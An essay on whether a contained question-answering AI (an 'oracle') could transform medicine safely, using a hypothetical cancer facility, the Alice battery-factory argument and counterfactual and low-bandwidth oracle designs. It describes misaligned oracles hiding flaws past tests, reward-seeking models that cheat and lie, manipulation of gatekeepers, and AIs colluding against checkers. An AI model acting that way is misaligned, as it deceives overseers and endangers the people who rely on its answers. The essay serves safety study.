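# Could a powerful AI kept in a controlled facility transform medicine and the economy without creating new dangers?

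## What a contained, question-answering AI is and what is hoped of it

A contained, question-answering AI is a proposed system that would be very capable but not allowed to act in the world. Its operators would keep it in a guarded facility and question it through a channel they control, and other people would carry out its answers. Writers on AI safety usually call such a system an oracle. Supporters expect it to produce new drugs, materials and mathematical proofs with much less risk than an AI that acts for itself. Critics reply that any answer powerful enough to change the world could also damage it, even if the AI stays contained.

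Suppose a government builds such a facility to work on pancreatic cancer. The AI runs on computers with no outside connection. Staff bring in protein structures, published papers and the records of past trials. They communicate with the AI only through stringent prompts, meaning narrowly specified questions with a fixed form of answer, such as "which of these 1,000 molecules binds this protein best?" The AI returns a number between 1 and 1,000. A committee passes the number to a laboratory in another city, where chemists make the molecule, measure how tightly it binds, and try it on tumour cells and then on animals. If the results are good, a hospital gives the drug to volunteers. The AI never orders a chemical, sends a message or spends money, and people decide what is done outside the facility.

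Besides having the AI pick from a list, the staff could ask it for a new molecule, a proof, or plans for a factory. More ambitious questions get longer answers, and the people outside have to take more of each answer on trust.

### Oracles, tools and agents

Containment means keeping an AI from affecting the outside world except through a channel its operators choose. *Superintelligence 15*, part of a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines an oracle as an AI that does nothing but answer questions. Containment concerns an AI's surroundings and "oracle" describes its job, so an AI can be contained without being an oracle, or the reverse. A public chatbot that only answers questions is close to an oracle but has virtually no containment. An AI that pursues a goal inside a sealed simulation is contained, but it isn't an oracle. The AI in the cancer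 facility is both. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, observes that people often assume an oracle is "boxed" (contained) and treat the study of oracles as the study of boxed ones.

An agent, at the other end, is an AI that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the agent "the central technical concept in AI" in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. Elsewhere, he describes a general-purpose intelligent agent as one that can choose its own actions in the real world. An agent told to cure pancreatic cancer might hire a laboratory, read the results and revise its plan without anyone approving each step. In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti warns that the systems AI companies hope to build would be agents with their own objectives and no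 longer tools under human control.

Tool AI falls between these two. It assists people, who still make the decisions and carry out the actions. For example, a program might mark suspicious patches on a scan for a radiologist. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reports the claim that tool AI poses fewer risks than agents, which is why some people propose it as a way to avoid the alignment problem altogether. An oracle can be a tool in this sense, one used only to answer questions.

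These categories are less distinct than they look. Bostrom also describes a "genie", which carries out one command and then waits for the next. *Superintelligence 15* reports his view that anyone who wants to contain a genie tightly might do better to ask an oracle for blueprints. It also reports that each type could more or less imitate the others. If staff asked their oracle every morning what to do next and always did it, they and the oracle would together act as an agent.

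Limiting an AI to answering questions does not remove its goals. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objects to the idea that such an "oracle" would need none. To find a good answer among all the possible ones, a system has to decide what to look up and which line of reasoning to follow, which is already a search directed at a goal.

The oracle may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. If it learned from laboratory scores, for instance, it might come to favour molecules that produce false readings over molecules that bind. Similar behaviour has appeared in existing systems. According to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them; when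 trainers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Paul Christiano, the researcher whose lectures the piece presents, is describing AI models in general, many of which have far more freedom than an oracle that returns one number. Even so, the facility's planners could hardly assume that their oracle would be honest.

### The hopeful case

*Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, argues that even a misaligned AI could yield great value in drugs, materials and mathematics if it were limited to text. The poster reasons that alignment has to be nearly perfect before it protects anyone, and that a partly aligned AI at large could be catastrophic. Even imperfect containment, by contrast, buys time for alignment research, which could take decades. The poster answers the objection that companies will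 not accept a restriction that makes their product less useful by saying that governments will have to regulate AI anyway, as they regulate nuclear power stations. The post does not estimate how much value an AI limited to text would provide, and it invites readers to point out errors in the reasoning.

The claim about misaligned AI is less odd than it sounds, because some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. *From Superintelligence*, an unsigned set of notes on Bostrom's book, lists this among the advantages of an oracle that its controllers do not trust. A mathematical proof is the clearest example, because a computer can check it line by line, whatever the motives of whoever wrote it. This is an independent check, meaning a test of an answer that does not rely on trusting the AI that gave it. Measuring how tightly the molecule binds is another.

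Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives the more cautious version. His oracle may be as intelligent as its makers like, but it answers only yes or no, or gives the corresponding probabilities, and it reads the stored information of the human race through a connection that lets nothing out. Russell admits that this means giving up robots, assistants and much else. He still expects "enormous economic value", since people could ask such a system whether an infectious organism causes Alzheimer's disease, or whether banning autonomous weapons is a good idea. (His two examples differ in a way that matters a good deal. Laboratories could go and look for the organism. No experiment of that kind exists for the weapons ban, and a government would have to take the answer or leave it.)

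Russell's support for the idea is conditional. In 2018 his research centre at Berkeley held a workshop on what to do if superintelligence were certain to arrive within a decade. Superintelligence usually means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, a definition that CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026) takes from a petition to halt its development. Russell proposed persuading developers to hold off on general-purpose agents and build an oracle instead, while researchers worked to make the oracle provably safe. He argued that developers might accept the restriction because a superintelligent oracle "would still be worth trillions of dollars", and that controlling an oracle is almost certainly easier than controlling an agent.

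An oracle would still not be easy to control, and Russell lists three difficulties. First, it would study its surroundings, including its questioners, as closely as people study physics. Second, if its objective is to give accurate answers in reasonable time, it has an incentive to acquire more computing power and to steer the questioners towards simple questions. Third, nobody has yet built a barrier that is secure even against ordinary humans. He thinks some of these problems may be easier to solve if the oracle is a logical or statistical calculator whose every conclusion provably follows from the information supplied, though the process that chooses which calculations to run would still have an incentive to gather resources.

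An oracle narrow enough to be safe may also be too narrow to be very useful. Arbital discusses an oracle that only reports whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. It may well be possible to build such an oracle safely, but Arbital does not see how to use it "to save the world".

### How much would count as a transformation

The verdict on the hopeful case depends on how much growth counts as transforming the economy, and neither Russell's trillions nor the "revolutionary amounts of utility" in the LessWrong post sets a threshold. A reasonable bar is growth several times faster than today's, sustained for a decade or more. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so an oracle whose answers raised it once by $2 trillion would add less than 2 per cent. That would be an enormous return on a single facility, but it would leave the economy recognisably the same. The word "transform"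 better fits a lasting rise in the growth rate. An economy growing by 2 per cent a year, roughly what rich countries are used to, doubles in about 35 years, while one growing by 10 per cent doubles in a little over seven.

AI would transform medicine if, within ten or twenty years, several of the diseases that now kill or disable most people became curable or preventable, with treatments that regulators have approved and ordinary patients receive. Promising molecules would not be enough, and one good drug for one cancer would be a great benefit but an ordinary kind of progress. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, has forecast something of this order for biology. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of turning frontier AI on disease, recalls his 2024 essay and remarks that two years later Americans may fairly ask which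 diseases have been cured.

Transforming the economy looks harder for a contained AI than transforming medicine. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2020), on *Human Compatible*, points out that Russell elsewhere imagines thousands of AIs that nearly everyone uses for nearly everything, from driving cars to sorting social media, and that keeping them all in boxes is no more plausible than keeping electricity in one. A drug's formula has to leave the facility only once for factories to keep making the drug, whereas driving and bookkeeping need the AI on the spot every day. A contained AI would have to change the economy through its inventions, while people and less capable machines went on doing the work.

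### Whether the AI stays in, and whether its answers are safe outside

Much of the debate about oracles concerns whether the AI could break out of the facility or talk someone into releasing it. A separate question is whether its answers are safe once they leave the facility, as they must if anyone is to use them. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, grants that oracles look more benign than AIs that act, but adds that owners could use them for selfish or destructive ends and that the answers themselves might be dangerous. He had already examined the problem in a 2012 paper with Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, which *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites for the point that isolation offers little guarantee when the AI is misaligned. The safety of the answers is less familiar than the risk of escape, but it matters more to anyone hoping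 for cures and growth, because even perfect containment would not ensure it. An answer can do harm in four ways.

The answer may contain a hidden flaw, a harmful property that users do not detect before acting on it. For example, the chosen molecule might bind the protein better than any other and pass its tests, but damage the heart after five years of use. The harm to patients would be the same whether the AI made an honest mistake or was misaligned and picked the molecule because of that damage. A stringent prompt reduces the risk somewhat, because an AI that can only return a number can select a flawed molecule already on the list but cannot create one.

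Another route to harm is dual use, where the same knowledge or technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) gives the example of an AI that could help design a vaccine but could also help design a deadly virus. It argues against banning such systems because a ban would forfeit the vaccine too. That may be right about bans, but a true and useful answer from the facility can still become dangerous depending on who reads it next, and the oracle's honesty does not protect against that.

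An AI's answers can also influence the people who read them. For example, if staff ask why it chose a molecule, its explanation might be so convincing that the committee skips the animal tests. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as expecting AI to reach superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence. That forecast comes from a social media post and isn't based on measurements, but it bears on how much free text a facility should let through. An AI has very little room to persuade if it can only answer with a number between 1 and 1,000, but a great deal if it gives policy advice. Such advice can alter events even when nobody intends to persuade, since, as *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* notes, an oracle's prediction may change the outcome it was meant to predict.

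Finally, success can have side effects even when the answer is correct, nobody misuses it and the reader's judgment stays sound. If the facility produced one cure after another, its owner would become the only source of treatments that every country needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in a post quoted by CBS News that companies that did manage to control superintelligent AI would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history". He was writing about AI companies in general, and an oracle's owner would have less power than someone who controlled obedient AI agents. Still, laboratory tests of the cures would not reveal this danger, because it arises even when the cures work.

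## The argument that useful answers carry danger out of the facility

Critics of the guarded facility have an argument that still applies if the AI never escapes and never talks anyone into anything. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that has no effect on the world does nobody any good.
2. An oracle affects the world only through people who act on its answers, so every benefit passes through them.
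3. When those people do not understand an answer well enough to foresee its results, the AI's choices steer their actions.
4. The channel that carries the benefit can therefore carry harm as well.

In the cancer facility, the channel is the number that the AI returns, and the people are the chemists and doctors who act on it. The AI's choice determines which molecule the volunteers take. The conclusion is only that harm can come through this channel. Many critics want to make the stronger claim that any answer able to transform medicine or the economy is dangerous. To show this, they must also assume that people cannot understand the most valuable answers. A supporter of oracles can accept the numbered argument and reject this assumption.

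### From the 2012 paper to Alice and the battery factory

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom took the mildest view in their 2012 paper, *Thinking Inside the Box*. They reviewed the known ways of controlling an oracle and called the exercise "generally discouraging". They thought that every design should include physical barriers but that these do not make an oracle safe, and that the other methods were variously insufficient, problematic or even dangerous. They still judged an oracle safer than an AI that is free to act, because keeping an AI contained and its answers accurate is a strictly simpler problem than making a general AI safe, and because containment gives operators more methods of control. They hoped only that the creation of superhuman AI "may turn out to be potentially survivable". A participant in a later online debate complained that this paper and others like it dwell on whether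 containment can work, which may lead readers to suppose that successful containment would be enough.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares are much less hopeful. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that it is easy to stop an AI from affecting anything. If its owners buried the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them, the AI would be safe, but it would not cure cancer.

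Suppose instead that the AI may talk to one person, Alice, whose job is to bring new technology out. Alice will have to do many things she does not fully understand, because the purpose is to build what people could not have built alone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she in effect becomes the AI's arms and legs. Their argument does not depend on manipulation, though they say readers often think it does. They believe a sufficiently capable AI could probably manipulate even a very suspicious gatekeeper, but Alice can build something harmful without being manipulated.

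A newcomer to an internet forum imagines a superintelligent AI in a box whose only goal is to produce, within a week, a text explaining how to make a perfect battery, and asks how this could kill anyone. Another participant replies with several short stories. In one, the AI asks for some experiments, and the user checks each one carefully, finds it safe and carries it out. After a few rounds, the world ends. In another, the AI returns a 23-megabyte file containing blueprints for a factory and programs for all its machines. The user builds the factory, and the world ends a week later.

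The stories don't explain how a battery factory destroys anything, so they illustrate the argument without giving much evidence for it. But they make Alice's position easy to recognise. Twenty-three megabytes of plain prose is about four million words. An engineering firm that received such a file would test parts of it, read the summaries, and then start building.

The newcomer objected that an AI that cares only about producing one text within a week has no reason to plan a catastrophe for afterwards. Someone else agreed that such a short-sighted ("myopic") oracle would be safe if anyone could build one. A further reply was that if the AI took "perfect" literally, even a one-week goal might give it the incentive Russell describes to acquire more computing power. The participants largely agreed about what the user would do with the file but disagreed about what the AI would be trying to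 achieve.

### Testing the premises

An AI with no effect is useless almost by definition, but that does not tell us how much danger comes with how much benefit. *If Anyone Builds It* concludes too quickly that the owners lose safety by making the AI useful. The number that comes out of the cancer facility carries about ten bits of information, while the battery file could carry up to 184 million. Either might be useful, but the battery file gives the AI more room to do harm.

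A narrow question also limits how bad the worst answer can be. Because people wrote the list of 1,000 molecules, the worst answer is a bad drug, which could injure many patients before the hospital withdrew it but could not spread from one person to another. A misaligned AI that recognised a hidden flaw in one of the molecules could still pick it every time, whereas staff choosing at random would have one chance in 1,000 of picking it. If the staff ask for a new design instead, the worst answer is no longer limited to what people put on the list.

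All the benefits of an oracle also pass through people, but chemists, unlike arms and legs, can refuse an instruction or delay it for a month while a colleague reviews it. This protection is limited by human judgment, because Alice can refuse only for reasons she can see. In the battery story with the experiments, the user approved each step separately, and the danger came from the steps' combined effect.

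The argument therefore depends on whether people can understand the AI's answers. *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the analogy of showing people in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They would not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they had not discovered. A superhuman AI's designs might likewise rely on laws unknown to us.

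The analogy is weaker than it first seems. The thirteenth-century owners could build the machine, switch it on and feel the cold air, so they could confirm that it worked without knowing why. But they could not confirm that it had no other effects. Twentieth-century engineers understood why their cooling machines worked, yet many of those machines used chlorofluorocarbons, which, as Think Global Health recalls, had already made a hole in the ozone layer before governments restricted them. People often understand a design without knowing all its effects, even when no AI is involved.

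People can also check some answers that they do not understand. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes having an AI write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. Both may be too long for anyone to read, but a checker of about 300 lines of code can confirm the proof. The proof covers only the requirements in the specification, which a person has to write. If the owner of the battery factory forgets to mention poisonous fumes, a valid proof will not rule them out.

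MIRI answers that checks of this kind cannot verify the answers that matter most. An AI's output has its real consequences only after passing through a huge and partly unknown world, and nobody can predict those consequences from the output alone. The essay argues that if people can foresee every effect of an AI's plan before carrying it out, that AI is much weaker than humans in the relevant field.

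This standard is too demanding for medicine, because no drug meets it. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still have no complete account of how they work. The essay's firmest claim also covers only "pivotal" outputs, meaning those that people could use to save the world from dangerous AI. The claim is that humans could not check any output powerful enough to do this. Even if that is right, it doesn't apply to a treatment for pancreatic cancer, which can be useful without being pivotal.

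### When the adviser knows what its users cannot check

The comparison with ordinary drugs fails in one important way, because a superintelligence could study the tests its invention must pass and look for a way past them. The side effects of anaesthetics did not come from any such attempt to get past a hospital's tests. *If Anyone Builds It* compares a superintelligence's invention to a machine built by an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick whoever inspects it.

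Suppose the facility's tests catch 95 per cent of harmful molecules, and one in every 100 molecules the AI proposes is harmful by accident. Then about one proposal in 2,000 is harmful and passes the tests. But if the AI is misaligned, knows the tests and wants a harmful molecule to pass, it will choose one from the 5 per cent that the tests miss, and the tests will give no protection. The staff in the cancer facility have given the AI the records of past trials, which show the kinds of danger that trials tend to miss.

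An independent check is more useful when it covers everything that matters about an answer than when it samples a few properties. Checking a proof covers the whole theorem, whereas a drug trial measures particular effects in particular people for a limited time. Operators could reduce the danger from incomplete checks by keeping some tests secret from the AI, or by asking only for things whose failures would show up early and do limited damage. They would then have to give up some of the more ambitious answers.

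Another suggestion is to have AIs do the checking. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, describes an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. The child cannot judge the candidates, but may be able to get them to criticise one another and then verify a few simple facts. The essay offers the hope that people could similarly use several AIs to expose the flaws in each other's work. In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky objects that sufficiently advanced AIs could cooperate against the people who set them to compete. For example, an AI that produced a design might promise the AI checking it a share of any gains in exchange for approving the design.

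In the essay, that objection concerns very advanced AIs that can reason reliably about each other's code, because each would have to verify that the other would keep its promise. It does not show that today's systems would collude. For weaker systems, a second AI may be a useful extra reader, but the staff would still need their own test, because two AIs trained in similar ways may overlook the same flaw without colluding.

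### Dangerous answers from an honest oracle

The last few paragraphs were about an AI that may be misaligned. Some of the oracle's answers could still be disastrous even if it were honest and as helpful as its makers could wish.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world is much better governed by then. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global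 output that lasts over a decade.

The condition about government matters because a black ball that is dangerous in today's world might not be under different conditions. Bostrom describes today's world as "semi-anarchic", meaning that states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, countries have no dependable way of solving their shared problems, and among billions of people a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

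Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A bomb needs kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, which has limited nuclear weapons to a few states. But if anyone could have made one from common household goods, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the chain reaction in 1933, would have had to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet. Few would have listened without an explanation, but explaining would have spread the secret. An oracle's staff could face the same choice if they asked for a cheap source of energy and the AI truthfully described one that could also easily be used as a weapon. They could keep the answer secret, but Bostrom regards secrecy as a stopgap at best, since other people can make the same discovery.

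A technology can lead to catastrophe even if nobody who has it wants one. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes missile submarines easy to track. A country that had it might expect to win a nuclear war by striking first, and its rivals, knowing this, might strike before it did. A contained oracle could therefore make the world far less stable by correctly answering a question about sensors.

A useful answer could also describe a profitable process that does a little damage each time someone uses it. Bostrom thinks half the world's population could plausibly adopt such a process to save less than 1 per cent of their yearly income, even if the combined result was catastrophic. An oracle that transformed the economy would have to offer people gains many times larger.

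And some disasters are simply mistakes. American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb they tested in 1954 to yield about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that part of the fuel would not contribute to the explosion. The fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. An honest oracle with incomplete information could make the same kind of error, and people might not check its calculations because it was usually right.

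If the hypothesis is true, a successful facility would draw balls much faster. Suppose one useful answer in 10,000 is a black ball. A facility that releases ten answers a year then has about a 1 per cent chance of releasing a black ball within a decade. At 1,000 answers a year, the chance is about 63 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true proportion, which may be zero. The calculation also assumes blind draws, which they would not be. Bostrom suggests imagining the balls with textures that give people some idea of the colour before they pull one out.

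That is the basis of his principle of differential technological development, which calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. A guarded facility might be quite good at this. Its operators could ask for better ways to detect disease outbreaks before they asked for new organisms, and they could hold an answer back while others examined it. Neither would be possible if anyone could question the oracle. Some participants in forum debates about oracles go further and treat long-term possession by several organisations as a disaster in itself. They think research should examine whether a single oracle, held for perhaps six months, could make the world safe before others had one.

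Bostrom calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it does not. The economist Robin Hanson doubts the alarm that often goes with the idea. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage with weapons, germs or computer attacks, but that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend. He also warns against basing policy on unlikely extreme cases, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law.

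Hanson's objection is a stronger argument against drastic measures, such as the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discusses, than against having someone read an oracle's answers before releasing them. A record of past harms is also a poor guide here, because the facility is meant to produce discoveries that people would not otherwise have made for a long time.

### A medical line of research that its own scientists want stopped

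The closest thing to a black ball in recent biology came from research with medical motives. Many of the molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same hand for each kind of molecule. Scientists have worked for decades on mirror-image versions of individual molecules. These could make longer-lasting drugs because the body does not easily break them down or react to them, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Some researchers hoped to create whole mirror-image bacteria, partly out of curiosity and partly because such cells might manufacture the useful molecules.

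In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), 38 scientists recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They concluded that mirror bacteria could probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that natural predators might fail to keep them in check. The bacteria could then cause deadly infections in many species and do irreversible harm.

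Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the forecast is based on what biologists know about ordinary cells and individual mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and say the ability to make one is at least a decade away. In 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers gave a similar warning, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report. The report also says British science advisers have stressed the uncertainty, because a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells.

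Even so, the history is relevant to the honest oracle, because the people who proposed mirror bacteria did so without bad intentions and knew more about the subject than almost anyone. Kate Adamala, the article's first author, had herself worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Most of the group at first doubted that the risk was serious. They changed their minds after an analysis, accompanied by a technical report of about 300 pages, that drew on immunology, ecology and plant biology as well as their own field.

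Suppose the cancer facility had asked its oracle for the best way to manufacture long-lasting drugs, and the honest answer had been a mirror cell. Chemists could have confirmed that the cell made the drug. But they hadn't asked whether the cell was dangerous, and a committee of cancer specialists might not have thought to check. An honest oracle could have helped if someone had asked what might go wrong, but people have to think of that question and be willing to act on the answer.

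The case is also good evidence that some useful knowledge is not dangerous. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that work on individual mirror molecules should continue, because the molecules might help to treat infections, metabolic disorders and cancer, and cannot reproduce or evolve. To the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Scientists could therefore keep most of the medical benefit without creating the bacteria. But they had at least ten years to agree on this, and an oracle that delivered a finished design would leave much less time.

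### What each side must assume about the AI

The Alice and battery factory examples can end in deliberate catastrophe only if the AI has aims beyond giving a good answer, knows enough about the outside world to predict what people will do with that answer, and can place the harm where their checks will miss it. If any of these conditions fails, the remaining risk is an honest mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares expect all of them to hold for a superintelligence trained with anything like current methods, but this is an assumption in the Alice example, not something it proves.

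An honest oracle can be dangerous whatever its aims, as long as it can make powerful discoveries and somebody will misuse them or fail to understand their effects. Anyone who hopes the AI will transform medicine or the economy already assumes that it can make such discoveries.

Supporters have to assume in turn that the oracle has no goals for what happens after it answers, or that it is worse at hiding flaws than the staff are at finding them. They must also assume that people can test the important effects of enough valuable answers, and that the operators will withhold the answers whose effects can't be tested. Critics find it odd to expect that an AI could find what every cancer researcher has missed but not what the testers miss. A system trained only on molecules might fit that description, because finding a molecule that binds a protein takes chemistry, while getting a harmful one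 past a committee also takes knowledge of the committee and its tests. The cancer facility's AI could learn both from the published papers and past trial records it reads.

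## Formal models of restricted questions and answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for ways to make an oracle indifferent to what happens after people read its answers, by controlling how it earns its reward. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that the oracle is as intelligent as anyone can imagine and tries to maximize its reward. They also assumed that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would bring it the largest reward, so an ordinary oracle would choose that answer.

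The operators could switch the oracle off after each answer, before anyone reads it. The oracle would then have no incentive to manipulate its readers, but also none to be right. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that keep the oracle safe and still give it a reason to be accurate.

### A reward for answers that nobody reads

In the counterfactual oracle, the operators ask for a forecast of something measurable, such as the percentage by which a drug will shrink a tumour. A random draw then settles what happens to the answer. Usually the operators shut the oracle down without a reward and read the answer afterwards. Occasionally they hide the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the real result, compares it with the hidden forecast and pays a reward for accuracy. The reward is

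R = I_E · S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value and E is the event that the answer stays unread. I_E equals 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not, so the oracle earns nothing when people read its answer. S is the score for accuracy.

S must be a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average score when the forecaster reports the expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A common choice is −(F − o)², the negative of the squared error. Suppose the drug is equally likely to shrink the tumour by 40 per cent or not at all. A forecast of 20 is wrong by 20 either way and scores −400. A forecast of 40 scores either 0 or −1,600, an average of −800, and a forecast of 30 averages −500. No forecast does better than 20. In general, the average score equals minus the variance of F, which an unread forecast cannot change,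 minus the squared distance between o and the expected value of F, so the oracle does best by reporting the expected value.

I_E makes the reward zero whenever the answer is read, so the oracle's average reward is the probability of E multiplied by its average score when E happens. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that the answer stays unread. In those cases nobody has seen o, so o cannot influence F, and an answer written to manipulate people is rewarded only for its accuracy.

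This works only if the oracle cannot predict whether people will read its answer. If it could predict that they would, it would have no reason to be accurate. The automatic scorer must also be impossible to manipulate. If an answer goes unread, the operators must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

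The largest assumption is that the oracle wants the reward its operators have defined. A misaligned oracle might accept a lower score for a chance to pursue some other aim.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors and customers saw a forecast, the company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For example, if they saw the oracle forecast 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the company earned 4.2 plus 3.6, or 7.8.

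The network learned only from the unread cases. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the read cases, because publishing a forecast that would have been accurate if unread raised the profit to 30 per cent above the forecast. For the same company, a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual oracle never gives that figure, because it forecasts the profit when nobody reads the answer.

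Operators could instead reward the oracle for forecasts that prove right after people read them, but several different forecasts may meet that test. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. An answer of 10 per cent would come true by discouraging everyone, and 90 per cent would come true by encouraging them. An answer of 80 per cent would also come true, though more precariously. By picking one of these answers, the oracle would determine the company's chance of success.

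The squared-error rule would also give the oracle a reason to steer the founder towards whichever futures are easier to predict. If an event forecast at 80 per cent does happen 80 per cent of the time, the average penalty is 0.16. For equally accurate forecasts of 10 or 90 per cent, it is 0.09.

An AI whose forecasts affect the outcome might even score better by giving an inaccurate one. Suppose 50 per cent is the only forecast that matches the chance it produces, and its average penalty is 0.25. A forecast of certain success raises the real chance to 90 per cent, so it is inaccurate, but its average penalty is only 0.1. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the honest forecast is the only one that scores best when forecasts cannot affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that cases like this exist for every such rule. The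 paper also constructs rules that make the possible inaccuracy as small as desired for yes-or-no events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters as another remedy.

Heitzig objects to the counterfactual design because its answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, which is no longer the actual world once someone does. He proposes that the oracle instead report a range, set by a rule that leaves it no discretion. Under a mild assumption, the range for a simple question about probability runs from the probability if no answer were given to the self-fulfilling probability that people would reach by asking again after each answer. The same idea applied to the fictional company gives successive forecasts of 6, 7.8 and 8.88, which approach 10.5. If investors act on the top figure in any range they see, the oracle would answer "6 to 10.5". If publishing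 the answer doesn't affect the outcome, the range shrinks to a single number.

Heitzig's objection matters a lot to the founder but much less to a chemist, because a molecule binds to a protein equally well whether or not anyone has read a forecast. In some medical cases, the counterfactual answer is more useful. If doctors read a forecast that an unconscious patient will not recover, they may withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies as forecast. They need to know what would happen if they continued treatment without having seen the forecast.

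### Running trials without seeing the answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a counterfactual oracle's answer to "Will this treatment work?" is useful only if someone tests the treatment in the cases where nobody reads the answer. Otherwise there is no result to compare with the forecast, and the oracle has no incentive to make a good one.

If the cancer facility asks about 1,000 treatments and hides 2 per cent of the answers, it will have to arrange about 20 trials without looking at the forecasts. It cannot choose the most promising treatments for these trials, because a random draw decides which answers stay hidden. If most of the treatments are useless, most of the trials will probably test useless ones. Since trials take years, the oracle's rewards will also arrive years late.

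Some of the hidden forecasts may warn of serious harm. Volunteers in these trials would be no worse off than volunteers today, who have no oracle to warn them. Still, an ethics committee would have to approve a trial knowing that a computer might already have stored a reliable warning that would justify stopping it. The facility could reduce the hidden share to 0.2 per cent and run about two trials. But an oracle that learns only from unread cases, like the one in the experiment, would learn very little from two results.

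Laboratory questions fit this design much better. If the staff ask how tightly each of 1,000 molecules binds to a protein, they need only about 20 measurements, which they would probably have been willing to make anyway, and they can read the forecasts for the other 980 or so. Binding forecasts don't show whether a patient will live longer, and the trials needed to find that out are the expensive part.

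### Choosing from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle. People always read its answers, but it can choose only from a list of answers that its operators wrote and believe to be safe. In the simplest version, the list contains "yes" and "no". The oracle may still have an incentive to manipulate someone, but the list doesn't include an answer that would do so.

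The size of the list limits how much the oracle can communicate. A choice between two equally likely answers carries one bit of information, so ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 candidate drugs. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Specifying each amino acid takes about 4.3 bits, so specifying an arbitrary protein of 100 amino acids takes about 432. There are about 10^130 such proteins, too many to list, let alone check for safety.

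The operators may not trust the oracle with even ten bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a case in which people are confident that messages of up to five bits are safe, but want the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. But if nobody can check the first half by itself, the two oracles can each supply part of a dangerous message, even though each half is within the five-bit limit.

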